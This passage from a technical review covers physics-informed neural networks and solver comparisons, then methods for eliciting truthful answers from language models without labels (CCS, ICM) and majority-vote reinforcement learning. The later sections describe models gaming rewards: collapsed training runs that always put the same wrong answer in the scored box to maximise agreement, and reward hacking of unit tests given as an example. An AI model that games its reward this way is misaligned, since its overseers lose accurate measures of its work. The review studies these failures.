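A flexible correction can also leave the temperature between the sensors uncertain, even if D is known. Suppose the rod has sensors at π/4, π/2 and 3π/4. The function t sin 4x is zero at all three sensors, at both ends of the rod, and everywhere at t = 0. A network could add this function to the true temperature and still match every measurement, and the correction could change to keep the residual at zero. The loss would then be zero even though the predicted temperature between the sensors was wrong.

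*Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) analyses this problem with a correction written as a sum of sine waves. It shows that the measurements may not determine the solution if the correction doesn't have as many parameters as there are measurements. Neural networks have far more parameters than most experiments have sensors, and the paper suggests that they often avoid the worst solutions only because they are slow to learn rapid oscillations.

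Designers can reduce the ambiguity by using what they know about the missing effect. If an engineer knows that heat escapes evenly along the rod, the correction shouldn't vary as rapidly as sin 4x. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) discusses a related method that adds the correction to the predicted values instead of the equation. It warns that this method needs enough prior information about the correction's scale in space and possibly time.

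A neural network can compensate for bad physics, as it has in models of river flow. Simple hydrological models treat the land as connected buckets that fill with rain and drain into the river. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) had a neural network adjust such a model's parameters over time. The combination predicted flows in British rivers about as well as a neural network alone. When they gave the bucket model implausible structures, the neural network effectively compensated for them, so the combined model's accurate predictions were not evidence that its buckets described the land correctly.

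*Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) proposes using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to check whether a combined model is effectively bypassing its physical constraints. The river experiment also suggests a simpler test, replacing the physical part with one that is clearly wrong and training the model again. If the predictions stay just as accurate, the physics contributed little to the accuracy, which came from the data and the flexible network.

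## What do constraints save, and how many labels are still needed?

Designers who can't write down a constraint can sometimes learn one from examples of valid outputs. Ren and colleagues call this method adversarial constraint learning, and their experiments also show how much a few ordinary labels help.

### Learning a constraint from a simulator

Their simplest task is to find the angle of a pendulum in each frame of a video. Training involves a simulator and two networks.

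1. The simulator generates the angles of an imaginary pendulum at five successive moments.
2. The main network predicts an angle for each of five successive video frames, processing each frame separately.
3. A second network, the discriminator, gives a score to each sequence of five angles. Training adjusts it to give simulated sequences high scores and predicted ones low scores.
4. Training then adjusts the main network so that its predictions get higher scores.

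The last three steps repeat many times. If D is the discriminator and f is the main network, training changes D to increase the following difference and f to reduce it:

(mean of D(y) over simulated sequences) − (mean of D(f(x)) over video sequences).

The discriminator replaces the constraint loss g, but it keeps changing during training. If the main network outputs the same angle for every frame, the discriminator can learn to distinguish those outputs from the simulated angles, which vary. The designer therefore doesn't need a separate sufficiency term to exclude constant outputs.

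Ren and colleagues used 136 frames for training and 34 for testing. Their network's predictions had a 96.3% correlation with positions marked by hand, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on a handwritten constraint. With so few test frames, the two results are effectively equal.

The domain knowledge is now in the simulator. Ren and colleagues watched the video, counted about 12 frames per swing, and set the simulator to produce swings of 10 to 14 frames with a fixed amplitude. If the true angle is θ = A sin φ, a network could instead output A − 2θ²/A, which equals A cos 2φ. This is also a sinusoidal swing with amplitude A, but it takes about 6 frames and doesn't distinguish left from right. The simulator excludes it only because simulated swings last at least 10 frames. It can't exclude −θ, because the mirror image of a valid swing is another valid swing.

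More generally, the discriminator compares predictions with examples as a group, so it can't detect whether a prediction matches its input. Suppose a network classifies images of the ten digits, all equally common, and the simulator supplies random digits as examples. A network that labels every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3 produces the same mixture of answers as a correct one. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair the ten kinds of image with the ten names, and the discriminator can't distinguish the correct pairing from the others.

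### How a few labels change the result

The second task was to locate the hips, knees and feet of people doing a jump and side-kick. The simulator approximated their legs as the sides of a widening trapezoid. The training videos contained 28 groups of about 16 frames, and Ren and colleagues varied how many groups had labels. A prediction counts as correct if its distance from the true position is at most a tenth of the body's height or width, whichever is larger. The scores in the table are averages over the six joints.

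| Labelled groups | Labels only | Labels and learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66% |
| 1 | 52% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 80% | 88% |
| 7 | 84% | 90% |
| 28 | 93% | 95% |

Trained without labels, the network got the shape of the legs right but placed them slightly to one side, because the simulator didn't specify exactly where in the image a person stands. One labelled frame would be enough to measure a constant shift. But the score kept rising as Ren and colleagues added labels, so the labels must have corrected other errors too.

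With one labelled group, the constraint added 30 points. The network then did almost as well as one trained on seven labelled groups without the constraint, which saved labelling roughly 90 frames. The saving came from the simulator and not merely from the unlabelled video, because a standard method for learning from unlabelled images scored only 55% with one labelled group. With all 28 groups labelled, the constraint added only 2 points.

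### When physics alone leads to still water

Labels can also help when the constraint already determines the answer but training doesn't find it. In *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations*, Liu (2026) studied the equations for the depth and horizontal flow of water in rivers and along coasts. The loss is computed over a channel divided into 1,326 cells. For each cell, it compares the rates at which the water's volume and momentum change with the rates implied by flow across the cell's edges, friction and the slope of the bed.

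In the main test, water enters a channel 15 metres long and flows around a block. Trained on physics alone, the network predicted almost still water everywhere except near the inlet. Its velocity error, measured against a standard solver called SRH-2D, was 0.166 metres per second, nearly as large as the average speed in the open channel, which is about 0.19. Still water satisfies the equations in every cell away from the inlet, and the loss averages over so many of these cells that the violation at the inlet adds little to it.

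Liu then added velocities from the solver at randomly chosen points, and in some runs the solver's full output at five times.

| Data | Physics loss | Velocity error (m/s) | Depth error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0.166 | 2.5 |
| 50 velocities | yes | 0.022 | 4.2 |
| 200 velocities | yes | 0.0077 | 4.5 |
| 200 velocities | no | 0.0100 | 1.5 |
| 200 velocities and full output | yes | 0.0070 | 0.3 |
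| Full output | no | 0.0063 | 0.3 |

The first 50 velocities removed most of the velocity error. With 200, adding the physics loss reduced this error by a further 23% but tripled the depth error. Liu presents the 23% reduction as evidence that physics is most useful when data are scarce. The run without data predicted still water, but its depth error was smaller than in the runs that combined physics with 50 or 200 velocities, because the real depth hardly varies. A designer who measured only depth would therefore have preferred it to those two. Each row appears to come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

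To explain the collapse, Liu multiplied the momentum predicted by the network trained on physics and 200 velocities by a factor α. At α = 0 the water is still, and at α = 1 the trained solution is unchanged.

| Loss | Still water (α = 0) | Trained solution (α = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.00391 | 0.00056 | 7 |
| Data | 0.00636 | 0.00002 | 310 |

Liu divides 310 by 7 and concludes that the data strengthen the gradient towards the right solution about 44 times. This overstates the effect, because a gradient depends on how far the loss falls, not on the ratio of its values. Between still water and the trained solution, the physics loss falls by 0.0034 and the data loss by 0.0063. If the two were weighted equally, adding the data would make the total drop in loss about three times as large. The ratio of 310 is so high mainly because the network had been fitted to those data,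 so the loss at α = 1 was close to zero.

The physics loss is nevertheless lower for the right flow than for still water, so the failure comes from training rather than the equations. The difference may be smaller for the network that actually collapsed, because water was still moving at its inlet, whereas α = 0 stops the water there too.

The placement of the labels matters as well as their number. Liu also modelled an hour of flow in a one-kilometre stretch of the Savannah River, starting from a flat water surface. A network given 200 velocities from the end of the hour had a velocity error of 0.07 metres per second at that time, compared with 0.60 for a network trained on physics alone. But twelve minutes into the simulation, its predicted water depth was wrong by 1.8 metres. The paper is unclear about whether this run included the physics loss. With the full solver output at five points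 in time as labels, the final velocity error was 0.032 whether or not the loss included physics.

### Competing with standard solvers

Liu's measurements came from a solver that had already computed the whole flow. For most differential equations, such solvers are the main alternative to constraint training, and they don't need labels either. The finite-element method, for example, divides a region into small pieces, approximates the solution on each piece by a simple polynomial, and solves a system of equations to find the polynomials' coefficients. Mathematicians have proved how the error shrinks as the pieces get smaller, whereas PINN training has no comparable guarantee.

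Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?*, compared the two methods on three kinds of equation in up to three dimensions. PINNs didn't beat finite elements on accuracy or on how quickly they found a solution. In some tests, a trained network computed the solution's values at new points faster.

More recent work hasn't reversed this result. *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a review otherwise favourable to PINNs, puts the relative error of standard solvers on simple benchmark problems at 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹². Ordinary PINNs often stop improving at 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ and take more computation to reach that error.

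Problems with many dimensions are a possible exception. Grossmann and colleagues note that finite elements can already be difficult to use in three spatial dimensions. Some problems in control and finance have hundreds of dimensions. A network doesn't need a grid, though it may still need very many collocation points.

Published speed comparisons are a poor guide to how well machine learning competes with solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on a fluid-related equation. They judged each comparison by two rules.

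- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can run faster on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough network with a highly accurate solver proves little. By that standard, a solver could be "faster" than itself.
- The standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons using stronger solvers, and the solvers outperformed the networks in seven of them. One network reported as 24 times faster than the solver was 10 times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand.

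The review left out PINNs because McGreivy and Hakim considered it already well established that standard solvers outperform them at solving equations. Most of the networks in the review learn from solved examples, so the 79% doesn't measure constraint training. McGreivy and Hakim also randomly sampled 60 PINN papers on fluids. Only 7 compared the method's efficiency with a standard solver's, and only 5 did so in the abstract. Of the 76 papers claiming a speed advantage, 61 put it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim take this as evidence, but not proof, that researchers tend to leave out unfavourable comparisons.

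### Training once and solving many times

A network may still save time if it learns to solve a whole family of problems. *Optimizing Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Solve Multilayered Static Linear Elastic PDEs* (2026) argues this for networks that calculate how layered materials deform. The network takes the material's properties as extra inputs, so one training run covers many designs, while a finite-element program has to solve each design separately.

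The time saved depends on how many designs an engineer needs. If training takes an hour and each solver run takes a second, the network can't save time until it has replaced 3,600 runs. The solver in that paper is a Python program working on a mesh of 2,601 points, which is small by engineering standards. A faster solver would raise the break-even number. The comparison also has to allow for any difference in accuracy.

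The designer could also use the solver to make labels and train an ordinary network on them. Liu's results support this when the solver can supply plenty of data, because adding the physics loss to full solver output brought no clear benefit. Constraints are more likely to help when each solver run takes so much computation that the designer can do only a few.

*NewPINNs* (Chandran, Makki and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with a conventional solver. The network outputs a state, the solver advances it, and training reduces the difference between the network's prediction and the solver's result. The solver handles boundary conditions and numerical stability, which avoids several of the usual failures. But the method gives up one attraction of PINNs, that they can solve an equation without a conventional solver.

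### Searching for unstable singularities

PINNs have been more impressive on a problem that many standard methods handle badly. A fluid equation has a singularity if a smooth flow can develop an infinite velocity or gradient in a finite time. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether this can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe ordinary viscous fluids. Some singularities are unstable, meaning they form only from exactly the right starting flow. A simulation that moves forward in time can easily miss them, because every rounding error grows and pushes the flow away from the singularity.

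Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, avoided moving forward in time by looking for flows that keep the same shape as they shrink and steepen. Burgers' equation without viscosity, uₜ + uuₓ = 0, shows how this works. Suppose that the singularity forms at t = 1 and that

u(x, t) = (1 − t)^λ U(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(1 + λ).

Substituting this into the equation removes time and leaves

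−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U)U′ = 0.

Apart from U = 0, the solutions satisfy y = −U − CU^(1 + 1/λ) for some constant C. The power of U is 3 when λ is ½ and 5 when λ is ¼, and both values of λ give smooth solutions when C is positive. When λ is 0.45, the power is about 3.2, and some of the solution's higher derivatives become infinite at the origin. Smooth solutions of this kind therefore exist only for particular values of λ, and smaller values correspond to more unstable singularities. In harder equations nobody has a formula for U, so training has to find both U and λ.

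Wang and colleagues excluded trivial solutions, such as U = 0, by requiring the output to have a chosen value at one point. They also built the known symmetries and the behaviour at large distances into the network. Like Andersen and Matsubara, they penalised the slope of the residual as well as its size. For some solutions, they trained a second network to correct the first network's remaining error.

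Wang and colleagues reported three new unstable singularities for flow through a porous material, three for the Boussinesq equations and one for a simpler one-dimensional model. With a boundary, the Boussinesq equations closely resemble the equations for a three-dimensional fluid without viscosity. The team had no correct solutions to compare the singularities with, so they used three other checks.

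- They measured the largest residual on a dense grid of points. It was mostly between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷, and about 10⁻¹³ for two solutions of the one-dimensional model that were already known.
- They fixed λ at values near the one they had found and trained again from five random starting points. For the Boussinesq equations, the residual rose as λ moved away from the reported value.
- They counted the independent ways in which a small disturbance to each solution would grow. The first unstable solution should have one, the second two, and so on, and the counts matched.

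The third check is the most informative because it tests a property that isn't in the training loss. But it isn't fully independent, since Wang and colleagues used PINNs for the counting too.

### From a small residual to a proof

A follow-up by Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025), *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, shows why the size of the residual wasn't enough. In the porous-material problem, they trained several networks with the same λ and different starting weights. Every network reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, but any two solutions differed by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ where the solution was steep. The signal that should have identified λ was also nearly the same for every value they tried.

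Training had focused too much on the steep region, where residuals are naturally large, and too little on the origin, where the evidence about λ is. Dividing the residual by the local steepness of the solution corrected this. The networks then agreed to about 10⁻⁸, in line with their residuals, and the team could confirm a fourth unstable solution. The new method also gave λ = 0.4713 for the one-dimensional model's second unstable solution, where the first paper had reported 0.4703 with a residual of about 10⁻⁷.

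Agreement between networks does not prove that an exact solution exists. A computer-assisted proof can do so by proving a bound on the residual that accounts for rounding errors, then showing that an exact solution must lie close to the approximate one. The second step links the residual to the error, which ordinary PINN training does not do.

In 2023, a team that included several of the same researchers used a PINN to compute the shape of a stable singularity in a fluid with a boundary. Chen and Hou proved that this kind of singularity forms, which supports the PINN's result. Their proof doesn't depend on that result because, as *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains, they started from an approximate solution computed by conventional methods.

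The 2025 paper that reported the unstable solutions said that a proof for the one-dimensional model was in preparation. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) surveys computer-assisted proofs about fluids, attributes its main examples to classical numerical methods, and calls neural networks "another promising route".

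## Can consistency alone draw true answers out of a language model?

A proof can confirm a PINN's solution even when nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Most answers from a language model, a network trained to predict text, can't be checked this way, and sometimes people can't judge them either. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect.

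Whatever the facts are, "yes" and "no" still can't both be the right answer to such a question. Burns and colleagues tried to find true answers inside a model using only this kind of logical constraint. They reasoned that models represent truth internally, because doing so helps with many tasks, and that few other features of a model would satisfy the same constraint.

### Contrast-consistent search

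Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a *probe*, a small formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and output).

1. Turn each question into two statements, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
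4. Train the probe to give each statement a probability p of being true. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, squashed into the range from 0 to 1.

The loss for each question is

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second, a sufficiency term, rewards confidence. The table shows why the loss needs both.

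| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 trivially minimizes the first term because its answers are perfectly consistent, but its loss on the second term is 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 satisfies the second term but not the first.

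The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels. They suggest that compound statements could identify the correct reading without labels. "A and B" is false whenever either part is false, so statements of this form should be false more often than their parts.

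CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models. A sixth model was also tested, but the averages exclude it because its developers had trained it on nine of the datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. For the model UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because it was misleading. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS finds what a model represents as true rather than what it outputs.

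A less noticed result in the same paper weakens the case for the loss. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, scored 70.1% on the differences between paired activations without any consistency or confidence term. Most of the accuracy therefore came from pairing the statements, and those terms added about one point.

Each answer was also correct for half the questions. If "yes" were always correct, every "Yes" statement would be true, and step 3 would subtract truth along with the last word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS may therefore depend on information about the labels. Later tests by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, partly support this. CCS did much worse after training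 only on correct solutions to maths problems, but no worse after training only on incorrect ones. The argument about subtraction doesn't explain this difference.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without identifying true answers. For any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, however arbitrary, a probe that outputs 1 for the assigned answer and 0 for the other has zero loss.

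Suppose that someone adds a random word to each of two questions. Each cell in the next table gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻).

| Question | Added word | Truth | "Banana" means yes, "Shed" means no | Detects "Banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Are whales mammals? | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average loss | | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The middle probe gives the wrong answer about whales but has the same loss as the true answers. The last probe only detects the word, so it gives both halves of a pair the same probability and can't reach zero loss. To do that, a distracting feature has to combine the word with the answer. All 2ⁿ ways to assign answers to n questions have zero loss, so the constraint alone can't identify the correct one.

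The theorem shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them or that a weighted sum of activations can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. (They used a symmetrical version of the loss, since the original is biased towards low probabilities. That is why 0.4 does better than 0.5 in the first table.)

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%) for contrast-consistent search (CCS), PCA and a clustering method. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated the two words perfectly.

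Another prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review, and ended with the question "What do you think?" The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This test is more realistic than "Banana", but its results are harder to interpret. The prompt practically invites agreement with Alice, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two sentiment words match.

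In the last of these experiments, the prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she deliberately got wrong. It did not state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate, so CCS, the method with a consistency loss, was less reliable here.

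### Replies and repairs

One reply is that a model may have only a few truth-like features, which people could list and examine. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this idea to Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, but they doubt the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. More rules of logic would exclude a feature such as "Banana", but not the beliefs of a coherent person who is wrong.

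Another possible reply is that a model's activations still contain the truth even when it outputs something else. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears, and simple probes could still recover the correct answers from their activations. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't show that consistency can pick out the truth.

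*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distraction by grouping similar pairs of activations and applying step 3 within each group. If "Banana" and "Shed" fall into separate groups, subtracting each group's averages removes the difference between them. Canavan and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, and it didn't change their conclusions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) calculated the probe directly instead of training it, which made the result easier to interpret but left its accuracy about the same.

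In an online summary of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for making AI systems safe. They were 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for more than logical consistency. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives the model all the labelled examples but one and records the probability of the missing label. Repeating this for every example measures how well the labels fit a single concept. The score for a set of labels D is

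U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D),

where I(D) counts logical contradictions and α, usually 50 at the start, sets the balance between the terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

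Logically, statements 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must statements 3 and 4. That leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. In the table, T means true and F means false, and the probabilities are invented to show how the score works.

| Labels for 1–4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, T, F, T | 0 | 0.95 | −10.3 |
| T, F, T, F | 0 | 0.70 | −71.3 |
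| F, T, T, F | 0 | 0.20 | −321.9 |
| T, T, T, T | 2 | 0.97 | −10.1 |

The third row mixes two concepts, so its labels are hard to predict. The second row is as consistent as the first, because it always labels the more harmful option. It scores lower only because the model learned the meaning of "harmless" in pretraining. Logic can't separate the first two rows, so the choice between them comes entirely from the model.

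The last row is a trivial solution. It breaks both rules (each contradiction counts twice in the formula) and still has the best score, because α gives predictability much more weight. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them as it goes.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks as the search proceeds. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately, since the search can correct early mistakes.

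The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different labels, and of CCS probes for comparison.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Labels from one person each | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
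| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

On the last task, people scored only about 60%, so the model's own labels were better than theirs. On the third task, the test answers are majority votes among four people, so the 68% score measures agreement with human opinion.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another model gave these scores, so this isn't a direct comparison with human judgement.

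Wen and colleagues also found a limit to the method. They built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model this rule. ICM did no better than guessing because, although a preference for the sun is coherent, the model doesn't associate it with good poems.

ICM can also recover views that differ from person to person. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the prompts asked for the opinions of particular groups or characters. On one survey dataset, labels from ICM gave an accuracy of 81.9%, and real answers gave 81.0%. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse. Coherence therefore helps, but it leads to whichever viewpoint the prompt brings out, whether or not it is true.

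### When something else is more prominent than truth

Standard test questions may make these methods look better than they are, because truth is usually the most obvious difference between a right and a wrong answer. Canavan and colleagues looked for harder cases. Their tests included *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels examples using its own previous labels, but not ICM itself. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had compared ICM with simple methods of this kind. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping gave labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

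When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so the size of the drop depended on how prominent the distraction was to the model.

Another dataset contained political statements, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, the predictions followed political leaning more closely. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

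Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A useful method would be less confident about the political claims than about the maths solutions. None of the methods clearly distinguished the two, even when they ranked the maths solutions well.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Consistency can also mean that a model gives the same answer when it tries a question repeatedly. *TTRL* (2025) uses this kind of consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model answers each question many times, and the method gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the others, without checking any of them against the correct answer.

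*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training drives the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The following invented example shows how this can raise accuracy without adding any information.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Correct attempts before | Correct attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the most common | 70% | 50% | 100% |
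| A wrong answer is the most common | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 44% | 70% |

Training raises accuracy from 44% to 70%, but a majority vote would already have scored 70% beforehand. The model now always answers three in ten questions wrong, though it sometimes answered them correctly before training.

*TTRL* reports a better result than this, with trained models that exceeded their initial majority-vote accuracy and came close to models trained on the true answers. That is possible only if learning from some questions helps with others.

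Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer the explanation that the effect of errors depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction, not on how many there are. Suppose, to simplify, that each of 400 questions pushes the weights by one unit, and that the majority answer is right for 300 of them. If the 300 right answers push the same way, they add up to 300. If the 100 wrong ones push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about √100, or 10. But if the wrong answers share a cause, such as confusing radius with diameter, they can add up to 100.

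In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors were as unrelated as errors from random rewards. Updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, within measurement error. This held at every stage of training they examined. Models trained on true answers still performed better by the end, so small differences apparently build up.

### How majority voting collapses

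Longer training can undo the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes runs in which the reward jumped while accuracy on other questions collapsed. A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, because all its attempts then agree.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes such a collapse. Models write their final answer to a maths problem in a marked box, and the vote counts only what is in the box. The collapsed model kept putting the same wrong answer there, while the reasoning before it stayed largely orderly. Programming and general knowledge tests don't use the box, so the model's scores on them barely changed and would not have revealed the problem.

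This is compatible with the findings of Wilson and colleagues. Unrelated errors cancel, but a model that puts the same number in every box makes the same error every time.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that collapse came sooner with 16 or more attempts per question, both with majority voting and with most rewards based on the model's confidence. One confidence reward, Self-Certainty, stayed stable but brought little improvement.

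*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder questions. When the majority is wrong, each update makes the wrong answer more common and increases its lead in the next vote. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers and predicts before training which questions don't yet have a settled winner.

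Several repairs use the size of the majority. In a model examined in *RESTRAIN* (2025), the majority answer's chance of being right was almost proportional to its number of votes. *RESTRAIN* therefore gives some weight to less common answers and penalises all the attempts when agreement is very low. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the majority is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. These repairs can't catch an error that the model makes almost every time, or errors in a collapsed model, where every majority is large.

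*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to answers that an external tool supports. The tool provides evidence from outside the model, so the method does not rely on consistency alone.

### The assumption that consistency needs

If a model answers "yes" to both a statement and its negation, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of statement-negation pairs must therefore be wrong in at least 10% of its answers. But a model with no contradictions could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, because reversing every answer keeps them all consistent. True answers must be consistent, but the consistency constraint has the kind of symmetry that also produces reasoning shortcuts.

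To get from consistency to truth, each method needs a further assumption about the model.

| Method | What the training rewards | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation | Truth is the most prominent remaining difference between the paired statements |
| ICM | Labels that predict one another | The concept that the prompt brings out is the intended one, and the model applies it correctly |
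| Majority vote | Agreement between repeated attempts | The right answer is usually the most common, or errors on different questions are unrelated |

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this dependence theoretically by treating coherence as a form of regularisation that favours answers already likely under the pretrained model. On this view, the whole process is partly supervised because its information comes from the human text used in pretraining, so the method can make better use of what the model has learned but can't correct mistakes the model makes coherently. For majority voting, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal account of when the model's own labels are reliable.

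People can use labels to test these assumptions, but only on questions they can answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that on other questions a method may fail without anyone noticing. One workaround is to train on easy questions with labels and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The team trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a model of 70 billion parameters, and 67% of the time with a model of 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%. A probe trained in the same way for the political statements still followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy.

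## What goes wrong when a program or written rule checks a model's answers?

Majority voting rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. On some tasks, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) can instead train a language model by rewarding answers that pass a check. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a program compares each response with a known solution or runs the response's code against tests, and the result becomes the reward.

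In mathematics, the known solution may be just the final answer, which is a label but doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning. Other checks need no reference answer. A test suite checks what a program does, a proof checker checks the steps of a proof, and a format rule might check that the response puts its answer in the right place.

### From a constraint loss to a reward

A checker does much the same job as a constraint loss, since it measures whether an output has a stated property. But a pass-or-fail result gives no gradient, which is why the rule about Peach and Mario needed a smooth formula. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model produce many responses. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, and r(y) is the reward for it, training tries to raise the average reward,

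Σ p(y) r(y).

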